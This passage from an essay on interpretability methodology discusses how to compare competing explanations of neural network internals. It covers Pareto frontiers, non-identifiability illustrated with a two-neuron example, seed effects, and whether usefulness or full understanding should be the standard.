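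We can use the frontier without assigning weights to the virtues, and it can eliminate an explanation that scores worse than R on all three. It eliminates fewer explanations as the list of virtues grows. If scores on different virtues were unrelated, the probability that one explanation beats another on all of them would be 1/8 for three virtues and 1/4,096 for twelve, which is about how many Ayonrinde and Jaburi list.

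Their advice combines these rules. At a minimum, an explanation must make testable predictions and give causal steps. They suggest using a Pareto frontier to compare accuracy with simplicity, and they let researchers weigh the virtues differently for different uses, though they regard simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness as the most important. This is sensible as long as researchers state the purpose and set the minimum requirements before they see the scores. Otherwise they can choose whichever rule favours the explanation they already prefer.

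### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation can also get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. In all cases, the field's usual criteria failed to pick out a single one. They found this in four forms:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour.
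- One circuit had several interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the network under intervention.
- One algorithm matched different parts of the network's activations.

A two-neuron network, invented for illustration, shows how two algorithms can both pass. It computes whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1:

- h1 = ReLU(a + b)
- h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- output = h1 − 2 × h2, where 1 means "yes" and 0 or less means "no"

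According to the first account, the network counts the ones and outputs yes if the count is 1. The two neurons together hold the count. According to the second, the network computes "at least one" and "both", and outputs yes if "at least one" is true and "both" is false. h2 holds "both", and h1 − h2 holds "at least one".

Both accounts predict all four outputs, and both pass interchange interventions. To test the second, researchers could copy "at least one" from the input (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1). This sets h1 − h2 to 0 while h2 stays at 1, so h1 is 1 and the output is 1 − 2 = −1, or "no", as the account predicts. The other swaps also match its predictions. For the first account, copying the count means copying both neurons, so the copied count always determines the output.

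Choosing between these accounts by score would therefore require a tie-breaker such as length, which may select the more convenient account but adds no evidence about which one is true. Researchers can more safely report what all the passing accounts have in common, such as that this network's answer depends only on how many inputs are 1. If two passing accounts predict different results for a new intervention, researchers can test them by running that intervention next.

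Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique internal explanation. The results of Méloux and colleagues give less practical reason to treat a high score as a sign that someone has found it. They don't strictly contradict the uniqueness claim, because an explanation could be unique even if the available tests fail to identify it.

Two teams may also disagree because they trained different networks, and each team's explanation can be correct for its own network. Over 50 training runs on S5, Chughtai et al. found that the random seed affected which representations a network learned and how many. He et al. prove that in groups where the order of combination doesn't matter, the representation that is strongest in a neuron at the start almost always ends up dominant. For groups in general, *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting which representations a network will learn as an open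 problem.

### Usefulness or full understanding

Researchers also disagree about how complete explanations should be. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for judging explanations by how useful they are on tasks, while Leo Gao argued for pursuing full understanding.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness. Researchers have tested SAE features, for example, by using them to make a model forget something or to build more robust classifiers. These tests let researchers compare SAEs with methods that involve no explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite *AxBench* (2025), which reports that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering language models, a weakness that a high score for loss recovered wouldn't have shown.

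An explanation can be useful without being right. The coset account led Stander and colleagues to replace ReLU with the absolute value, which improved their networks, but the same change also improved networks that couldn't have been using cosets. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a cancellation between neurons. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms sum to zero across the network, so switching to |x| roughly doubles the useful signal.

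Full understanding matters most for inputs that nobody has tested. *Math for AI safety* points out that two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm they learned. If both also do equally well on the available tasks, we can't distinguish them by usefulness either.

The permutation networks also show how much work full understanding takes. They have one hidden layer and perform a task that mathematicians understand completely, yet after three papers Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only about half of the networks they examined. Anyone making a decision about a current language model will therefore have only a partial explanation. Testing that explanation on the task is a reasonable way to judge it if the researcher can observe the result and correct mistakes, as when removing a bias from a classifier, but a poor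 way to judge a claim that a model will never do something.
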